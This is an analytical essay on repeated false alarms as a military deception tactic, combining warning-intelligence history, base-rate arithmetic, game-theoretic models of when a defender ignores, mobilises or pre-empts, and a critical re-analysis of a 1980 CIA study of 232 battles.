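# Repeated false alarms as military deception: how they dull a defender and when they provoke attack

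## How repeated false alarms wear down a defender

Repeated false alarms are a method of military deception that soldiers call conditioning. An attacker masses troops near a border, holds exercises or sets off the enemy's warning system, then does nothing further. The attacker repeats this until the defender stops reacting and the real attack looks like another false alarm. The risk is that the defender may believe one of the alarms and attack first.

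The cry-wolf effect is the fall in response to alarms after earlier ones proved false. It is named after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who shouts "wolf" for fun until the villagers stop coming, and then a real wolf eats the flock. In war, truthful reports can have the same effect. An attacker has to gather troops, fuel and ammunition beforehand, and the defender's sentries, aircraft or satellites will usually see some of this. An attacker who cannot hide these preparations can still make them seem routine by repeating them without attacking.

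A false alarm here is a sign of attack, or an alert raised on such a sign, that no attack follows. A miss is a real attack that raised no alert, or whose alert nobody acted on. People who issue disaster warnings use nearly the same terms, but in *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, a "near miss" is an event that came without warning and could have done harm but did not. The note says it has long been thought that false alarms desensitise people to danger, which is a weaker claim than saying it has been shown.

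### Habituation, discounting and the cost of responding

Three different processes can produce the cry-wolf effect, and accounts of surprise attacks often run them together.

Habituation is the weakening of a reaction to something that keeps happening without consequence. A lookout who has watched the same lorries drive up to the frontier every Tuesday stops looking at them without ever having judged them harmless. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2*, a field manual on battlefield deception, describes a related weakness, that people often fail to notice small changes in what they are watching, even when the changes add up to a large one. An attacker can therefore repeat the same build-up or make each one a little larger than the last.

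Someone who has heard five warnings from the same agent, and seen five dates pass quietly, has reason to believe the sixth less. Cynthia Grabo, a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, argued in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that the more seemingly false warnings a service has issued, the likelier people are to doubt the last, valid one. Her main example is the winter of 1939–40, when Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The Allies still received warnings, some of them through the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, who was getting information from the deputy of Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces.

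The informant's listeners were wrong to disbelieve him. Grabo points out that his earlier warnings had been valid when he gave them, and that the Germans then changed the date. His listeners trusted him less because no attack came, but he could know only the plan, and he had reported it correctly. A false alarm is a sound reason to discount a source only if the source was wrong about the enemy's plan at the time.

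A defender can also believe a warning as firmly as before but refuse to act on it because the last response was too great a burden. Grabo notes that large mobilisations are very expensive and that they disrupt and alarm the population. Reservists leave their jobs, and a minister who called them up for nothing has to explain why.

These processes line up fairly well with American doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* has planners ask whether the person they want to deceive sees the event, what he concludes from it, and what he then does or does not do. Habituation interferes with seeing, discounting with concluding, and reluctance to pay again with acting. This distinction helps in reading the record of a surprise. An observation missing from the log suggests habituation. An estimate that lists the build-up as routine suggests discounting, and a recommendation to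 mobilise that a cabinet rejected as too expensive suggests reluctance to pay. The remedies also differ. Fresh observers may cure habituation, but they do not help a government that cannot afford to call up its reserves again.

### Where false alarms come from

Some false alarms are the attacker's own work, planned in order to condition the defender or to test his reactions.

Other false alarms are a by-product of real military activity. Training resembles preparation for war because it uses the same units and roads. Attackers also postpone real attacks. The reasons Grabo lists include late units and supplies, poor coordination between services, bad weather, high tides, soggy ground, indecision among the leaders, mediation by third parties, and suspicion that the date has leaked. Hitler's postponements in the winter of 1939–40 are an example. Nothing in her account suggests that he meant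 them to deceive, but they had the effect a deception planner would have wanted.

Defenders also cause false alarms themselves by setting their detectors to react early or to faint signs. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* describes the same problem with earthquakes, where giving people time to take cover may mean sending an alert before anyone can tell how strong the earthquake will be. This leads to more false alarms and less confidence in the system. Grabo saw a similar irony in intelligence work, where good collection and perceptive analysis produce the first warning earlier, and a warning that comes months ahead of a slow build-up looks wrong for months.

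A sentry may not be able to tell these origins apart, but each calls for a different remedy. A defender can retune a detector, and two armies can agree to announce their exercises to each other. The defender's remedy for planned false alarms is to find a sign that is much more likely to appear before a real attack than during an exercise. Grabo's work suggests looking at logistics. The movement of combat units is the easiest thing to see, but it may finish some time before the logistic build-up does, so stocks of fuel and ammunition may reveal more than a count of tanks. Exercises use supplies too, though, and an attacker willing to commit the resources can also stage a logistic build-up.

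Some alarms that a defender counts as false were correct. A warning is self-negating when the defender mobilises in response and the attacker, seeing that surprise is lost, calls off the attack. Afterwards the warning looks false, because all anyone can see is an expensive mobilisation and no war. Grabo did not use the term, but she described the problem when she wrote that it can rarely be proved that a forecast averted a disaster, and that "a non-event attracts no attention." A defender who counts every quiet outcome against the warning service will therefore trust it too little, especially when its warnings have prevented attacks.

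Fear of raising a false alarm can also discourage people from giving warnings. In ten studies with 5,342 participants in all, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks. The participants expected that if the danger did not materialise, others would think them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. The studies covered natural, technological and financial risks, not military ones, but if intelligence officers feel the same pressure, false alarms will reduce the number of warnings as well as the response to them.

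### Why most alarms are false even with a good detector

Defenders have a statistical reason to discount alarms. The predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real. It depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks occur regardless of any alarm. People easily confuse predictive value with the detector's accuracy, but when attacks are rare, the predictive value is far lower.

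Suppose an attack comes on 1 night in 1,000. A detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights. Over a million nights (an absurd span, chosen to give whole numbers) there are 1,000 attacks, of which the detector catches 990. There are also 999,000 quiet nights, and 1% of those is 9,990 false alarms. The defender hears 10,980 alarms, and 990 of them, about 9%, are real. In general, with b for the base rate, h for the share of attacks caught and f for the share of quiet nights with a false alarm:

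predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Even a detector with a small error rate will give mostly false alarms here, because quiet nights outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. An alarm that is false ten times out of eleven is still useful, since it raises the estimated chance of attack from 0.1% to 9%. If no alarm sounds, the chance falls to about 1 in 99,000. An officer who says that the alarm is nearly always wrong is correct, but he may still be making a bad mistake if he ignores it.

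A defender who fears missing an attack will want a more sensitive detector. Every detector has a threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it goes off. Lowering the threshold catches fainter attacks but also causes more false alarms from birds, storms and training flights. The table compares some thresholds at the same base rate, using invented figures.

| Over 1,000,000 nights with 1,000 attacks | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
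|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, false alarm on 1% of quiet nights | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| More sensitive: catches 99.9%, false alarm on 5% | 999 | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Stricter: catches 80%, false alarm on 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| The original detector, with a build-up staged on 1 quiet night in 20 | 990 | 10 | 58,941 | 1.7% |

The more sensitive setting catches nine more attacks and adds almost 40,000 false alarms. If the people who answer those alarms tire of them and ignore even one real alarm in a hundred, they will miss enough attacks to cancel the gain.

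The bottom row shows the attacker's effect. The detector still works correctly on the staged nights, when it goes off because it finds real troops in real positions. But by creating nights that look like attacks and are not, the attacker has cut the value of its alarms by more than four-fifths. A defender who responds less to such alarms is reasoning correctly from the record, so conditioning can work on careful people as well as lazy ones.

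A second detector can restore the value of an alarm. If both detectors have the original 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of attack rises from 9% when one goes off to about 91% when both do. This works only if their errors are independent. A staged build-up sets off both detectors, so the second adds very little. Grabo warned of a similar problem, false confirmation, in which reports from apparently separate sources all come from one origin.

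The other is a change in the base rate. In a crisis where attack is likely on 1 night in 20, the original detector's alarms are real 84% of the time. This fits Grabo's observation that governments judge an adversary's intentions mainly by the political atmosphere in calm periods, but give far more weight to military preparations once a crisis has begun. A conditioned defender can go wrong by applying the false alarm rate learned in quiet years to a more dangerous year.

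### Ignore, prepare or strike first

A defender may ignore a deliberate false alarm. This is the aim of conditioning, but the attacker benefits only later, when the defender treats the real attack with the same indifference.

The defender may prepare by calling up reserves, moving units forward or dispersing aircraft. If the alarm was covering a real attack, the attacker has lost surprise and may call it off. If it was only a rehearsal, the attacker can still gain from the response. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the purposes of deception include making an adversary waste resources and reveal his strengths, dispositions and intentions, and a defender who rushes to his posts does both in plain view. The effort of preparing again also brings him closer to the point where he stops responding to alarms.

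The defender may instead pre-empt, striking first because a convincing false alarm has led it to believe that the opponent is about to attack. The defender's preparations can also provoke the opponent. Grabo cautioned that a large mobilisation in answer to a warning might deter an undecided adversary but might also provoke a strike that would not otherwise have come. Where nuclear weapons are involved, she thought, the fear of provoking war could outweigh the fear of surprise. The defender's choice of response depends on the chance of attack, the burden of each response and the consequences of a mistake.

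### Conditioning in doctrine and in warning studies

American doctrine treats conditioning as a standard tool. The Joint Chiefs list it among both the functions and the tactics of military deception, and they include exercises and training among the physical means of deceiving. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) says planners can desensitise an enemy to a pattern of behaviour, or lead him to expect that a routine will continue while they prepare something else. It adds that a series of feints, which are attacks that involve real fighting but are meant to mislead, can condition an enemy to react badly to the main attack in the same area.

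Magruder's principle, the U.S. Army's general rule for deception, holds that it is easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to change it. This explains part of the appeal of repeated false alarms, which let the attacker create the belief beforehand, without hurry, through mostly genuine activity. The Army conceded in *FM 90-2* that some of its deception maxims were anecdotal and had never been formally tested, though for cry-wolf methods it cited a 1981 CIA paper that compared past battles with and without false alerts.

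Grabo, who wrote on warning, gave analysts two pieces of advice that are in tension. They must not hold back a warning because the attack might be postponed, but they must not present the worst case every time, since that is also crying wolf. She also wanted commanders to understand that an apparent delay is no reason to relax. This is sound advice, but it requires them to bear the burden of repeated alerts that come to nothing.

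Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy and surprise, explained why a defender might dismiss signs of attack even without repeated false alarms. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, calls this Handel's risk paradox, in which the riskier an operation looks, the less likely the victim thinks it is, and so the less risky it becomes for the attacker. A defender may dismiss signs of attack because he has seen them before, because the attack seems mad, or for both reasons. Handel's 1977 article, *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, advised states to build their plans, deployments and mobilisation systems on the assumption that they will get no warning time, rather than rely on sharper warning.

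## A model of when an alarm is ignored, answered or pre-empted

A simple model can show the points at which a defender should switch from ignoring an alarm to mobilising, and from mobilising to striking first. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real army.

### Two thresholds

Let p be the defender's estimate of the chance that an attack is coming. L is the loss if the attack catches the defender unprepared, and R is the smaller loss if the defender has mobilised. M is the cost of mobilising, which the defender pays whether or not anyone attacks. W is the cost of striking first, including the war that follows. The average cost of each choice is then:

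- ignore: pL
- mobilise: M + pR
- strike first: W

The defender does better by mobilising than by ignoring the alarm when p > M/(L − R), and better by striking first than by mobilising when p > (W − M)/R. These two probabilities are the defender's response thresholds.

If L = 100, R = 40, M = 5 and W = 35, the defender should mobilise once the chance of attack passes 5/60, or 1 in 12, and strike first only once it passes 30/40, or 3 in 4. At an even chance of attack, the expected loss is 50 from ignoring the alarm, 25 from mobilising and 35 from striking first.

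The lower threshold is related to a weather forecasters' rule that a person should take precautions when the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied that rule to Aesop's villagers. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour costs $60 at $10 each, and three sheep are worth $600 at $200 each, so the boy should have shouted whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was at least 10%. Up to 90% of his shouts could then have been false without anyone making a mistake, but the villagers gave up when about two in three had been false.

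Slantchev's *Military Threats* describes a threshold similar to the upper one here. A government facing an ultimatum waits if it thinks the chance of attack is at most one half, and strikes first if it thinks the chance is higher. New information can make it switch from waiting to striking even though its preferences haven't changed, just as a convincing alarm in this model can push p past 3 in 4 while L, R, M and W stay fixed. Slantchev also points out that states often move forces to extract concessions rather than to fight, and that these moves can look the same as preparations for war. An attacker who only wants to frighten the defender may therefore push p higher than it intended.

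Changing the losses moves the thresholds, sometimes by a lot. If good shelters and dispersed airfields cut R from 40 to 20, a mobilised defender loses at most 25, even when attack is certain. Striking first would lose it 35, so mobilising is always better. The mobilising threshold also falls to 1 in 16, so the defender will put up with more false alarms before it stops responding. If R stays at 40 but M rises above 21, mobilising never gives the smallest loss, and the defender should go straight from ignoring alarms to striking first when the chance of attack reaches 35%. This is dangerous for a country whose army consists mostly of reservists.

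The model so far assumes that mobilising does not make an attack more likely, but Grabo's warning about provocation gives reason to doubt this. Suppose mobilising adds 10 percentage points to the chance of attack. The defender should then mobilise only when the chance of attack is above 15%, and should strike first when it is above 65%. The range in which mobilising is the best choice shrinks at both ends.

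Whether mobilising provokes depends on the opponent. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström model an extremist who sends a public message to two sides that are each deciding whether to act aggressively. A hawkish extremist can make both sides more aggressive if aggression by one makes aggression more attractive to the other, but cannot manipulate them if aggression makes the other side back down. So a third party can also raise a false alarm, but it needs two opponents who are each inclined to answer force with force.

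### Learning from false alarms

The defender now has to estimate p. Suppose it starts out knowing nothing about the opponent, and so considers every possible share of real alarms equally likely, from none to all of them. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If n alarms have sounded and all have been false, the chance that the next one is real is

p = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The 2 appears because a uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen one real alarm and one false one. At the first alarm p is 1/2, after one false alarm it is 1/3, and after two it is 1/4.

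With the costs above, the defender mobilises from the first alarm. After ten false alarms p has fallen to 1/12, where mobilising and ignoring cost the same. After eleven it is 1/13, and the defender ignores the next alarm. If mobilising costs 10 instead of 5, the lower threshold rises to 1/6 and the defender stops after five false alarms. An attacker can therefore make the defender stop sooner by raising the cost of each response, for instance by timing its exercises for the harvest, when reservists are hardest to spare.

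Suppose the defender also sees a sign that is five times more likely before a real attack than during an exercise. The defender then multiplies the odds of attack by five. At the first alarm the odds are 1 to 1, so they become 5 to 1 and p rises to 5/6. After ten false alarms the odds are 1 to 11, so they become 5 to 11 and p rises to only 5/16.

| False alarms so far | Chance that the next alarm is real | Cheapest response | Chance if the sign also appears | Cheapest response |
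|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (50%) | Mobilise | 5/6 (83%) | Strike first |
| 1 | 1/3 (33%) | Mobilise | 5/7 (71%) | Mobilise |
| 5 | 1/7 (14%) | Mobilise | 5/11 (45%) | Mobilise |
| 10 | 1/12 (8.3%) | Mobilise or ignore | 5/16 (31%) | Mobilise |
| 11 | 1/13 (7.7%) | Ignore | 5/17 (29%) | Mobilise |
| 55 | 1/57 (1.8%) | Ignore | 5/61 (8.2%) | Ignore |

The same sign leads the defender to strike at the first alarm and to mobilise at the eleventh. The early alarms therefore carry the greatest risk of pre-emption, and the later ones give the attacker its best chance of surprise. An attacker who wants to condition a defender has to avoid frightening it too badly in the first few alarms, which is a reason to begin with small exercises. In this example, one harmless exercise brings the defender back below the upper threshold.

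The defender only narrowly prefers to strike at the first alarm. At p = 5/6, mobilising costs about 38 on average and striking costs 35, so a defender who put the cost of war at 39 would mobilise instead. The strike also has a 1 in 6 chance of starting a war nobody had planned, and the defender would probably never learn that the alarm was false, because the war would seem to confirm it.

The starting belief matters just as much, because a more suspicious defender is harder to surprise and easier to provoke. A defender who begins as if it had seen one real alarm and nine false ones puts p at 1 in 10. It ignores alarms after only three false ones, and it would not strike at the first alarm even if it saw the sign. A defender who begins as if it had seen three real alarms and one false one puts p at 3 in 4, so it is at the threshold for striking before any sign appears. It would take 33 false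 alarms to lull it.

People do not follow such thresholds exactly. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half and 75 for the rest. In each round, some saw only the chance of loss, some only a recommendation, some both and some neither. The recommendation always followed the threshold rule, so a player trying to keep the most tokens should have done equally well with either forecast.

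When the right move was to depart from what they would otherwise have done, players given the probability did so more often than players given the recommendation. Bolton and Katok attribute this to a stronger cry-wolf effect after recommendations, which sound certain and then turn out wrong. Giving both kinds of forecast captured most of the benefit of each. The players were students playing for about $17, and they faced none of the political consequences of a mobilisation, but the result suggests that a warning service should state the chance of attack as well as recommending a response.

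### An attacker who chooses when to attack

Laplace's rule treats alarms as if an unchanging process produced them, like draws from an urn, but an attacker can decide which alarm will be real. If it knows that the defender stops mobilising after eleven false alarms, it will stage eleven exercises and attack on the twelfth. The defender then estimates the chance of attack at 1 in 13, when the true chance is close to 1. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made a related argument that an opponent will save a deception until the stakes are high, so its good behaviour beforehand proves little.

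Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, named this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. The fallacy is to assume that a thinking opponent, like the weather, does not respond to what one does. Staying indoors does not change the chance of rain, but a driver's decision to speed depends on whether he expects police, and the police patrol more when drivers speed.

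In his example, drivers want to speed only when no police are around, and police want to patrol only when drivers speed. Whatever the two sides choose, one of them would do better to switch. The only stable outcome is a pair of mixed strategies, in which each side chooses at random with fixed odds and neither can gain by changing its own odds.

The same solution applies to alarms. Let G be what the attacker gains by surprising an unready defender and K what it loses by attacking a ready one. Calling off the attack is worth nothing either way. If the defender responds to alarms with probability r, an attack is worth (1 − r)G − rK on average. The attacker is indifferent between attacking and holding back when that is zero, which gives

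r = G/(G + K)

With G = 40 and K = 10, the defender should answer four alarms in five, chosen at random. If it answers fewer, the attacker does best to attack every time, and if it answers more, the attacker does best never to attack, which leaves the defender no reason to keep answering. The attacker must also keep the defender indifferent between answering and ignoring an alarm, so it attacks at 1 alarm in 12, the defender's lower threshold. The defender's response does not depend on how many alarms have been false. After eleven false alarms, it still answers the twelfth with probability 4/5.

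In equilibrium, each side's odds of acting depend on the other side's costs. If the defender lays minefields that raise K from 10 to 40, the attacker still attacks at 1 alarm in 12, but the defender answers only half the alarms and so is unready for half the attacks instead of a fifth. Tsebelis derived the same result for crime, where a heavier penalty reduces policing and leaves the rate of offending unchanged, though he allows that it may cut offending until the police notice and relax. Cheaper mobilisation does make attacks rarer in the alarm game. Cutting M from 5 to 3 lowers the attack rate from 1 alarm in 12 to 1 in 20.

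Tsebelis argued that players arrive at the same odds even if they simply switch to whatever has been working better, so the result does not require brilliant strategists. As indirect support, he cited the failure of studies to establish that heavier penalties deter crime. That is weak evidence, because a real but small effect would also be hard to find. The assumption that the game is repeated many times is harder to accept for war, because an attacker may launch only one surprise attack in a generation and neither side gets much practice.

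A defender does better if it can commit in advance to a rule for answering alarms. If it answers 81% of them under a rule it cannot change, and the attacker believes this, the attacker would lose on average by attacking and so does not attack. The defender then spends about 4 per alarm, compared with about 8 in the mixed equilibrium. However, every alarm will now be false, and a finance minister will question why the army keeps answering them.

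So far the attacker has known how likely the defender is to mobilise, but not whether it will mobilise for a given alarm. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) makes the same assumption in a game about sorting security alerts. If the attacker can watch the response before committing itself, randomising doesn't help the defender, because the attacker will call off the attack whenever the defender has mobilised and go ahead whenever it has not. The defender then loses 100 if it ignores an alarm and 5 if it mobilises, so it should answer every alarm, provided that it can mobilise quickly and visibly. Its average loss is lower than in the mixed equilibrium, and there are no attacks.

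But every one of those alarms will look false afterwards, because the defender's response to each warning prevents the attack. A defender who applied Laplace's rule to this record would stop responding after eleven alarms and be attacked on the twelfth. A hostile neighbour can also keep raising alarms just to make the defender spend money on mobilising, since twenty mobilisations harm the defender as much as one successful surprise. Stopping can still be a mistake in that case, even though the expense is a real concern.

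An attacker can also exploit a defender who learns in a more sophisticated way. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) studies games in which the defender infers the attacker's aims from how it responds to different ways of guarding targets. The attacker misleads the defender by responding as an attacker with different aims would. It keeps doing so after the defender has settled on the wrong plan, and it profits from that plan. In conditioning, by contrast, the attacker drops the pretence when it attacks.

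### When the person raising the alarm has different interests

The model has so far treated the defender as a single actor, but in practice an intelligence service raises the alarm and a government decides whether to respond. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models a similar division between an authority that can order people out of a building and an evacuee who decides whether to obey.

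In their game, there is either a threat or no threat, and both players know how common threats are. The authority receives a signal, such as a smoke detector's reading, that is right with a known probability. It then orders an evacuation or does nothing. If ordered to leave, the evacuee decides whether to do so without seeing the signal. Without an order, the evacuee stays. The authority incurs a loss when it issues an order, a further loss if the evacuee leaves, and another if the evacuee is hurt. Leaving reduces the evacuee's risk without removing it.

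The evacuee leaves when the chance of a real threat, given an order, exceeds the cost of leaving divided by the harm that leaving prevents. This threshold has the same formula as M/(L − R). The authority has its own threshold, which may differ because the authority weighs costs differently.

Rigos and colleagues listed eleven kinds of equilibrium, then discarded those that depend on exact coincidences among the numbers or on implausible beliefs. The rest fall into four groups. In the first, the authority never orders an evacuation, because an order is too costly or nobody would obey. In the second, threats are common and detectors poor, so the authority always orders an evacuation and the evacuee always leaves. In the third, the full-compliance equilibrium, the authority orders an evacuation exactly when the signal indicates a threat, and the evacuee always obeys. In the fourth, the cry-wolf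 equilibrium, the authority also gives some orders when the signal indicates no threat, and the evacuee obeys only some of the time.

The cry-wolf equilibrium arises when the authority wants the evacuee to leave even after a reassuring signal, but the evacuee would leave only after an alarming one. In an invented example that meets these conditions, 200 of every 1,000 occasions are real threats and the signal is right 80% of the time. It therefore indicates a threat on 320 occasions, of which 160 are real. The evacuee will leave only if at least 27% of orders are real. On the authority's scale, an unprotected evacuee's expected harm is 100, leaving prevents 85 of it, an evacuation counts as a loss of 3 and an order as a loss of 1.

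The authority gives an order on all 320 of those occasions and on half of the other 680. Of these 660 orders, 180 (27%) are for real threats. The evacuee obeys half of the orders, so escapes only 90 of the 200 threats. If the signal is instead right 90% of the time, the authority no longer wants an evacuation after a reassuring signal. It gives 260 orders, and the evacuee obeys them all and escapes 180 threats.

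Rigos and colleagues accordingly recommend better detection as the main remedy. Making orders more expensive to give would also restore compliance, because the authority would stop giving the doubtful ones, but they call this wasteful. They also recommend announcing drills, because an evacuee who cannot tell a drill from an emergency has to count every drill as a possible false alarm. This is a reasonable inference from the game, although the game contains no drills. It also contains no memory, since the evacuee disobeys because he understands the authority's motives, not because earlier orders turned out to be false alarms. The advice also assumes that the announcement is honest, but an army can announce an exercise to its neighbours as cover for an attack.

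Roulston and Smith concluded that forecasters should warn less freely than the standard rule implies. They assumed that people obey more often when fewer warnings prove false, and that the forecaster can fix a public threshold for issuing warnings. In their simplest case, where precautions cost little and every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold is about 58%, while the standard rule would put it near zero. In Rigos's model, by contrast, the authority gives more orders in the hope of moving a reluctant evacuee, and its orders lose credibility as a result. But Roulston and Smith found that the higher threshold cut average losses by less than 5% where confident forecasts are rare and people are quite intolerant of false alarms. Both conditions probably apply to warnings of war.

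Neither model includes an enemy. *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) adds a terrorist who delays an attack when the public is alert. The public then takes the quiet for a false alarm and responds less to the next warning. In equilibrium, this leads either to long periods of continuous warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels. Bakshi and Pinker recommend that governments decide on warnings and security deployments separately, so that they can send out guards without warning the public.

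Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, found that an enemy who delays can sometimes help the defender. In their game, an expert with private information warns a decision maker and wants to be believed the next time as well. The enemy can damage the expert's credibility by waiting, which adds to the decision maker's fatigue. The expert therefore exaggerates less to avoid too many false alarms, and the decision maker can trust the warnings more. Under some conditions, the expert and the decision maker both gain from the expert's power to exaggerate, because it brings more defensive action and makes the enemy delay its attack longer.

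## False alerts and surprise in 232 battles, 1914–1973

The models in the previous section predict that a defender will respond less as false alarms mount up. *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, an April 1980 report by the CIA's Office of Research and Development and its contractors, checked deception planners' rules of thumb, including the belief that crying wolf works, against records of 232 battles fought between 1914 and 1973. Surprise occurred in 92% of the battles that came after false alerts and in 67% of the others. However, nearly all the battles with false alerts also involved deception, which accounts for most of the difference.

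### How the battles were chosen

The data came from *Stratagem* (1969), in which Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, collected military operations from 1914 to 1968 and examined both sides of each, including the attacker's plans, the leaks and warnings, and the victim's intelligence. The introduction to *Deception*, a 1972 seminar paper by Davis and Grabo, gives his results for 168 battles. Of 50 attackers who achieved intense surprise, 17 far exceeded their objectives and one was defeated. Of 50 who attacked without surprise, one greatly exceeded expectations and 30 were defeated. Whaley judged deception to be the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of strategic surprises and 57% of tactical ones.

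These battles were not a random sample. In the 2007 reprint of *Stratagem*, Whaley explained that only six of his cases had come to him already labelled as deception. About halfway through the research, he decided to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, and to search other sources if he found even faint hints of it. This is a good way to find hidden deceptions but a poor way to measure how often deception leads to surprise, because he searched hardest where surprise had occurred.

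The record of false alerts may have a similar flaw. After a disaster like Pearl Harbor, investigators search for earlier warnings and false alerts. Few historians look for the false alarms of a garrison that was ready when the attack came.

The data used in 1980 may also omit strategic battles that involved neither surprise nor deception. Van Vleet (1985), in *Tactical Military Deception*, a US Army major's thesis, re-analysed Whaley's data and sorted the battles into three lists: strategic cases with surprise, deception or both; tactical cases with surprise, deception or both; and tactical cases with neither. There is no list of strategic cases with neither. Suppose a defender sat through several false alarms, took the next one seriously and was ready for a large offensive that involved no deception. That battle would count against the cry-wolf effect, but it would not appear in any of the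 lists. If the data used in 1980 had the same gap, they were biased towards surprise.

### The 1980 figures

The CIA researchers counted a battle as a cry-wolf case if one or more false alerts had come before it. This measure is crude because it treats a defender who has had one false alarm like a defender who has had ten. In the earlier model, the defender stopped mobilising only after eleven. Comparing battles by the number of earlier alerts would test conditioning better, since conditioning should make surprise more common as that number rises.

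Of the 232 cases, 224 were usable. The first two rows of the table compare battles with and without false alerts, and the other four split the same battles by whether there was also deception.

| Before the battle | Battles | Surprise followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 26 | 24 | 92% |
| No false alerts | 198 | 132 | 67% |
| Deception and false alerts | 23 | 23 | 100% |
| Deception alone | 115 | 106 | 92% |
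| False alerts alone | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Neither | 83 | 26 | 31% |

They tested the difference between the first two rows with chi-square, which measures how far the counts in a table are from those expected if the two things were unrelated. Surprise succeeded in 70% of all 224 battles. If false alerts made no difference, it should have succeeded in about 18 of the 26 battles that followed them and failed in about 8. It succeeded in 24 and failed in 2. The chi-square value is 7.15, or 5.99 with a correction that makes the test more cautious with small numbers. Both are above the critical value of 3.84, which chance alone would exceed only one time in twenty.

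So the association is unlikely to be due to chance if the battles are independent and the sample is fair, but neither can be safely assumed. Whaley's 1969 list counts the German attacks on the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 10 May 1940 as three cases, although they were parts of one offensive. If the 1980 data also count them as three and treat Hitler's postponements as false alerts, three of the 26 cases come from a single series of postponements.

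The result also depends on very few battles. If Whaley's collection left out three battles in which the defender was ready despite earlier false alerts, adding them would cut the uncorrected chi-square to about 3.0, below the critical value. Adding missing battles in which the defender was ready and there had been no false alerts would raise it.

### Do false alerts add anything to deception?

Deception was used in 23 of the 26 battles with false alerts (88%) but in only 115 of the 198 without them (58%). Surprise is far more common where there is deception, so the battles with false alerts would show more surprise even if the alerts had no effect. If battles with false alerts had the same surprise rates as those without, both with deception and without it, about 22 of the 26 (85%) would have involved surprise. The difference in deception therefore accounts for more than two-thirds of the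 gap in surprise rates between battles with false alerts (92%) and those without (67%).

A fairer test of false alerts separates the battles with deception from those without. Among the 138 battles with deception, surprise did not follow in nine, none of which involved false alerts. If false alerts made no difference, the probability of this would be about 0.18 (one-sided exact test), above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Among the 86 battles without deception, surprise followed in one of the three with false alerts and in 31% of the rest. These rates are practically the same, but three battles are too few to show much.

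The Mantel–Haenszel test compares battles with and without false alerts, separately for cases with and without deception, and then pools the results. The chi-square value falls from 7.15 to about 1.3, so the data barely show an effect of false alerts once deception is taken into account.

False alerts may still have added to the effect of deception. Deception without them led to surprise in 106 of 115 cases, which left little room for improvement. All 23 cases with both ended in surprise, but the difference is not statistically significant. It would have taken 44 surprises in 44 cases to get a p-value below 0.05.

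Whaley looked hardest for deception where there had been surprise, so his record of deception partly reflects surprise. Controlling for deception may therefore hide part of any real effect of false alerts. The figures are too few, and the two factors overlap too much, to separate their effects. The 92% therefore can't be taken as the success rate of repeated false alarms.

### Alarms that never led to a battle

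All these figures cover only battles that took place, so they leave out false alarms that no battle followed. Some of those alarms were ordinary exercises, and others may have been self-negating warnings.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Sixty attackers each raise several false alarms and then prepare a real attack. Thirty-four call it off when the defender responds once more. The other 26 attack, and 24 of them achieve surprise. A historian who listed the battles would find surprise in 92% of them, although the false alarms worked for only 40% of the attackers.

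This pattern can arise even if conditioning has no effect, because attackers choose when to attack. If they go ahead only when they can see that the defender has not mobilised, every battle will be a surprise, whether the defender was tired of false alarms or had never believed in the threat.

False alarms that provoke the other side are also hard to find in the data. Some lead to no fighting, like the British ruse of 1916 that drew German troops to the Belgian coast and set off an invasion scare in Britain. When a frightened state does strike first, a list of this kind counts it as the attacker and records whether its victim was surprised. Whaley included the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began after Egypt moved its army into Sinai. In a table about surprise, that case would count as a success for the attacker, although an alarm had helped cause the attack. The 1980 figures therefore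 don't show how often false alarms lead to pre-emption.

### Most false alerts were not part of a plan

The CIA researchers found that false alerts had rarely been a planned part of the deception. In their table, only 23 of the 138 deceptions came with false alerts, so deceivers could have planned them in at most one deception out of six. Some deceivers did condition defenders deliberately, as the Germans did with jamming before the Channel Dash of 1942 and the British did with raids before the bombing of Peenemünde in 1943. But the 26 cases are mainly evidence about defenders who had alarmed themselves, or whom an enemy had alarmed without meaning to.

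The study's examples were Pearl Harbor, Darwin, Korea and the Tet offensive. In June 1940, a year and a half before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington put Army forces in Hawaii on alert against a possible raid. The alert lasted for weeks, and no raid came. More warnings followed in 1941. On the morning of 7 December, a little over an hour before the bombs fell, the destroyer *Ward* reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Earlier submarine contacts had turned out to be false, and the admirals waited for confirmation.

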